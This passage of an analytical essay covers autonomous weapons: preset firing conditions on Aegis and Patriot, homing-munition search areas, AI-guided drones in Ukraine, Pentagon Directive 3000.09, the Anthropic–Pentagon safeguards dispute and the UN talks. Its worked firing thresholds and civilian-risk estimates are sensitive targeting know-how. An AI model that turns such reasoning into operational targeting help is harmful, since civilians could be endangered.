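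Aegis, the system on the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, lets a crew write much more detailed conditions. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons, described them in the 2018 book *Army of None*. Crews prepare and test sets of conditions, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, in advance. On most settings, a person still has to act before a missile leaves the ship. On the most automatic setting, the ship fires at whatever meets the conditions unless somebody intervenes.

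Patriot crews can set their batteries differently for ballistic missiles and for aircraft. A ballistic missile falls much faster than any aircraft flies, along an arc no airliner follows, so automatic fire against it is easier to justify. The distinction protects aircrews only if the computer classifies each object correctly, which it failed to do in 2003.

A set of preset conditions for automatic fire is a rule of engagement written in advance. For example, a captain might allow automatic fire at any object that is closing on the ship, within 15 nautical miles, below 300 feet, faster than 400 knots and not answering IFF. A typical subsonic anti-ship missile, flying at about 550 knots, would meet every condition. Iran Air Flight 655 would not have met two of them, because it was flying at almost 13,000 feet and 385 knots. A jet slowing to land on a carrier would be too slow to trigger automatic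 fire, even if its IFF had broken down.

But an attack drone flying at 100 knots would also escape. The captain could lower the minimum speed to 80 knots to catch such drones, but then helicopters and landing jets with faulty transponders would qualify as targets too. The captain has to set the minimum speed hours before knowing which aircraft will turn up.

In effect, the captain has ordered "weapons free" within narrow limits of distance, height, speed and time, and something stricter everywhere else. This resembles mission command, with the computer as the subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues compared machines with the principles of mission command and answered "yes and no" for several of them, because so much depends on the machine's role and setting. A lieutenant can call the bridge or use common sense in a case the captain did not foresee, but a doctrine statement covers only what its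 writer put in it.

### Missiles that find their own targets

Time and area matter just as much for homing munitions, which use a seeker in the nose to find the target near the end of their flight. Suppose a crew fires at a tank that can drive at speed v, and the missile takes time t to arrive. The tank may then be anywhere within a distance v × t of where the crew last saw it. If civilian vehicles are spread evenly over the area, the seeker may come across

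civilian vehicles = density × π × (v × t)²

If a tank is moving at 30 kilometres an hour and there is one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, the expected number of civilian vehicles in the search area is about 0.09 after a flight of 20 seconds. After 60 seconds it is about 0.8, so tripling the flight time makes the risk nine times as high.

American policy reflects the same idea. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, treats a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the crew selected. An operator may also select a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general, because a weapon set to attack any tank of that model would be choosing its own targets.

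Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres, which would hold 314 civilian vehicles at a density of one per square kilometre. A boundary around the search area would reduce that number but let some tanks escape.

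Weapons that search for a type of target have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, looks for radar emissions and dives at their source. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar, so the drone is fairly unlikely to mistake one for a target. But its receiver cannot detect civilians living beside the radar, so its operators have to check the surroundings before launch.

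### How far drones choose targets in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links, and operators often lose control of a drone just before it hits. Software now steers many drones on their final approach. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) puts the distance at the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that in about 17 seconds. The operator has already picked the target, so under the American directive such a drone is semi-autonomous.

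If the link fails during those 17 seconds, nobody can call off the attack, although the law requires an attacker to cancel when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An artillery shell cannot be called off after firing either, and its flight lasts longer. The drone compares well with the shell if the operator had a clear view when the software took over.

In June 2025 Ukraine used drones in Operation Spiderweb to attack bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue if they lost the signal. A military airfield suits this kind of weapon because it contains few civilians, and few other objects look like a parked bomber.

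A smaller number of drones appear able to find, choose and attack targets with no operator. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, which Russia first used in February 2025, can do this. According to a 2021 UN report, the Turkish Kargu-2 may have done so earlier in Libya, but the drone's maker denies it.

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relayed an investigation of the attack by *The New York Times*. People had sent the drone to the station, but Ukrainian officers and specialists believe its software chose what to hit there. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reported that they found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage, with software that apparently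 used images to pick out propane tanks. They also found a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

All three outlets rely on the same investigation, and the specialists worked from wreckage. The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody steered the drone at the end, but weaker evidence of how much choice the software had. If the account is right, the drone hit roughly what its designers meant it to hit. Civilians died because people decided to send it to a petrol station in a city.

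24 Chasa also reported Ukrainian claims that Russia had been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Until then, both sides had mostly used machine vision to guide drones to targets that an operator had already chosen.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The policy defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once someone switches it on. The policy's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

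The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor mentions a "human in the loop". American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. By that reasoning, a captain who writes good firing conditions for Aegis and turns on the automatic setting at the right moment has exercised judgment.

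An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before forces receive it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will

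- finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator
- take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets
- work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts
- accept corrected software quickly if it misbehaves.

The law-of-war review is separate, and operators must still follow their rules of engagement.

Four groups of weapons need no senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks; supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles; and systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemptions for defensive systems allow them to target only equipment, not people. These exemptions match almost exactly the conditions that make the Phalanx acceptable. The directive does not apply to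 mines, cyber weapons or unguided munitions.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is loose because it can depend on how a force uses a weapon. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. Removing the operator from that decision might require only new software or new orders, though the directive forbids regional commanders to do this without senior approval.

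Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the reviews. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had needed one as of 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say whether any weapon had passed. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and noted that the policy does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones.

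On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and later that month the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* that the Pentagon had not published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

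The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

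### A new command and a dispute with a supplier

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command but must notify Congress, that the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and that some of the planned budget powers may need legislation. Two months later the project's leaders issued a memo with near-term deadlines, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

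The army already has orders to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance. None of this changes rules of engagement directly, but a single command for autonomous weapons would probably shape the training and tactics that Directive 3000.09 relies on to keep human judgment in place.

Commanders also depend on companies for the software. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued,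 according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

The courts have split over the designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood.

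The government's case rests on the chain of command, in which officers, unlike suppliers, answer to elected leaders for the use of force. The June memorandum requires that contracts or other means prevent companies from disabling or secretly altering AI systems that troops depend on. A commander whose missile defence stopped working because of a contract dispute would have good reason to support the government's position.

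However, "lawful" is a broad limit. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the department can rewrite or waive it, while a contract term would be one of the few limits it does not control. A supplier may also know better than its customer where its model fails.

Anthropic wanted a narrow condition. American forces used Claude to help rank targets in Iran, but people formally approved the attacks, so this was not a fully autonomous weapon, and the condition would not have stopped the strike on the school in Minab. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That definition would make such software subject to the reviews, but it would also slow down many tools that only advise.

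### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks agreed to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. The experts doing the work will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported.

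The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and restricts the rest. A Phalanx firing at missiles would probably remain legal, though perhaps with limits on where and for how long a crew may leave it on. The ICRC cited a UN resolution in October in which 163 states called for negotiations.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, asked for a one-year negotiation. The groups fear unlawful killings and attacks for which nobody is held accountable. LB.ua listed Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, even though Ukraine relies on increasingly autonomous drones.

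The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States can cite its own directive as evidence that a military can set limits without a treaty. A government that expects its enemies to ignore a ban also has reason to fear being the only one to obey it. Verification would be difficult because an inspector could not tell from looking at an Altius whether an operator will make the final decision, which depends on software and orders.

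The opponents have also weakened the non-binding text. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, relaying *The Washington Post*, reported that American and Russian diplomats worked on the September draft for about 15 hours behind closed doors and removed the requirement that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethics, and a provision that a person check certain targets before an attack. The account comes from three unnamed people. If it is accurate, the opponents objected to more than making the rules legally binding, since the Pentagon's own directive already requires rigorous testing and human judgment.

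### Would machines keep to the rules better?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in the late 2000s that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or wish for revenge, and it can hold fire even when it risks being destroyed. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians.

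The argument is strongest where people break clear rules. The Iranian operator who destroyed Flight 752 was supposed to wait for an order. A launcher that could not fire without a code from the coordination centre would have saved the 176 people on board. But the inquiries found that the crew of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado acted within their rules. A machine that applied those rules perfectly to the same mistaken identifications would have fired too.

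Rules of engagement mostly give permission to fire, but software tends to turn that permission into an instruction. In 1981 an American commander let several Libyan aircraft go although the exercise rules allowed an attack. A weapon set to fire automatically under the same rules would have fired at every one in range. Programmers could add a condition for such cases, but only if somebody foresaw them.

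A machine also follows whatever rules its owner gives it. Some Russian drone crews near Kherson have attacked people who were plainly civilians, and software programmed to follow the same commanders' orders would not have prevented this.

How well a rule survives translation into code depends on what the software has to measure.

| Rule | What the software has to measure | How well it can do so now |
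|---|---|---|
| Stop after a set time | Time | Reliably |
| Stay inside a set area | Position | Well, unless jamming disturbs navigation |
| Fire only within set speeds and heights | Movement | Well, with a good radar track |
| Spare aircraft that answer IFF | A coded reply | Well, but silence proves little |
| Never attack people | Whether a person is there | Partly, since cover and vehicles hide people |
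| Fire only at hostile intent | Purpose | Poorly, except in narrow cases |
| Spare those who surrender | The meaning of what people do | Poorly |
| Hold fire in case of doubt | How unreliable its own reading is | Poorly in unfamiliar conditions |

Even the easy rules have weak points. An area limit is only as accurate as the weapon's estimate of its position, and jamming has already sent Ukrainian drones into Estonia and Latvia. A time limit can run on a clock inside the weapon, which needs no outside signal. A cautious designer would therefore combine the two limits, so that a weapon that has lost track of its position still stops on time.

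Hostile intent is easiest to code when one kind of movement almost always means an attack, as with a missile skimming the sea towards a ship. With crewed aircraft, defenders often have to act and watch the response, as the F-14 crews did when they turned away from the Libyan MiGs five times. Software could fly those turns, but it would still need a rule for deciding whether the MiGs' fifth turn back towards the F-14s meant an attack. That depends partly on politics, recent events and what the other pilot may have misunderstood.

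Surrender has no standard form. Soldiers raise their hands, drop weapons, wave cloth or lie still, and a wounded soldier may be unable to signal at all. Fighters sometimes fake surrender. A program can learn to recognise raised hands, but the law also protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender in other ways or are too badly hurt to fight, provided they stop fighting and do not try to escape. Ukrainian drone operators have led surrendering soldiers across the front line, exchanging signals with them for several minutes.

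A programmer can code the rule on doubt simply by setting a minimum for the classifier's probability, but that probability is least trustworthy where doubt matters most. Shaya's networks usually labeled an unfamiliar vehicle as a familiar one, and a high score in such a case reflects the limits of the training data. Engineers can add a second program that looks for unfamiliar inputs and blocks the shot, but such programs also miss some cases, and an enemy can design decoys that look familiar.

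These difficulties matter much more when software authorizes firing than when it only limits it. If software wrongly classifies an enemy soldier as surrendering, he survives, but if it misses a real surrender, the weapon kills someone the law protects. A force can therefore use an imperfect surrender detector to block attacks long before one is reliable enough to authorize them. On a ship under missile attack, though, wrongly blocking fire could get the crew killed.

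The directive requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it cannot finish its attack within the commander's limits. Jamming may prevent the swarm sent after the scattered tanks from contacting an operator. The drones would then have to break off, and some of the tanks would get away.
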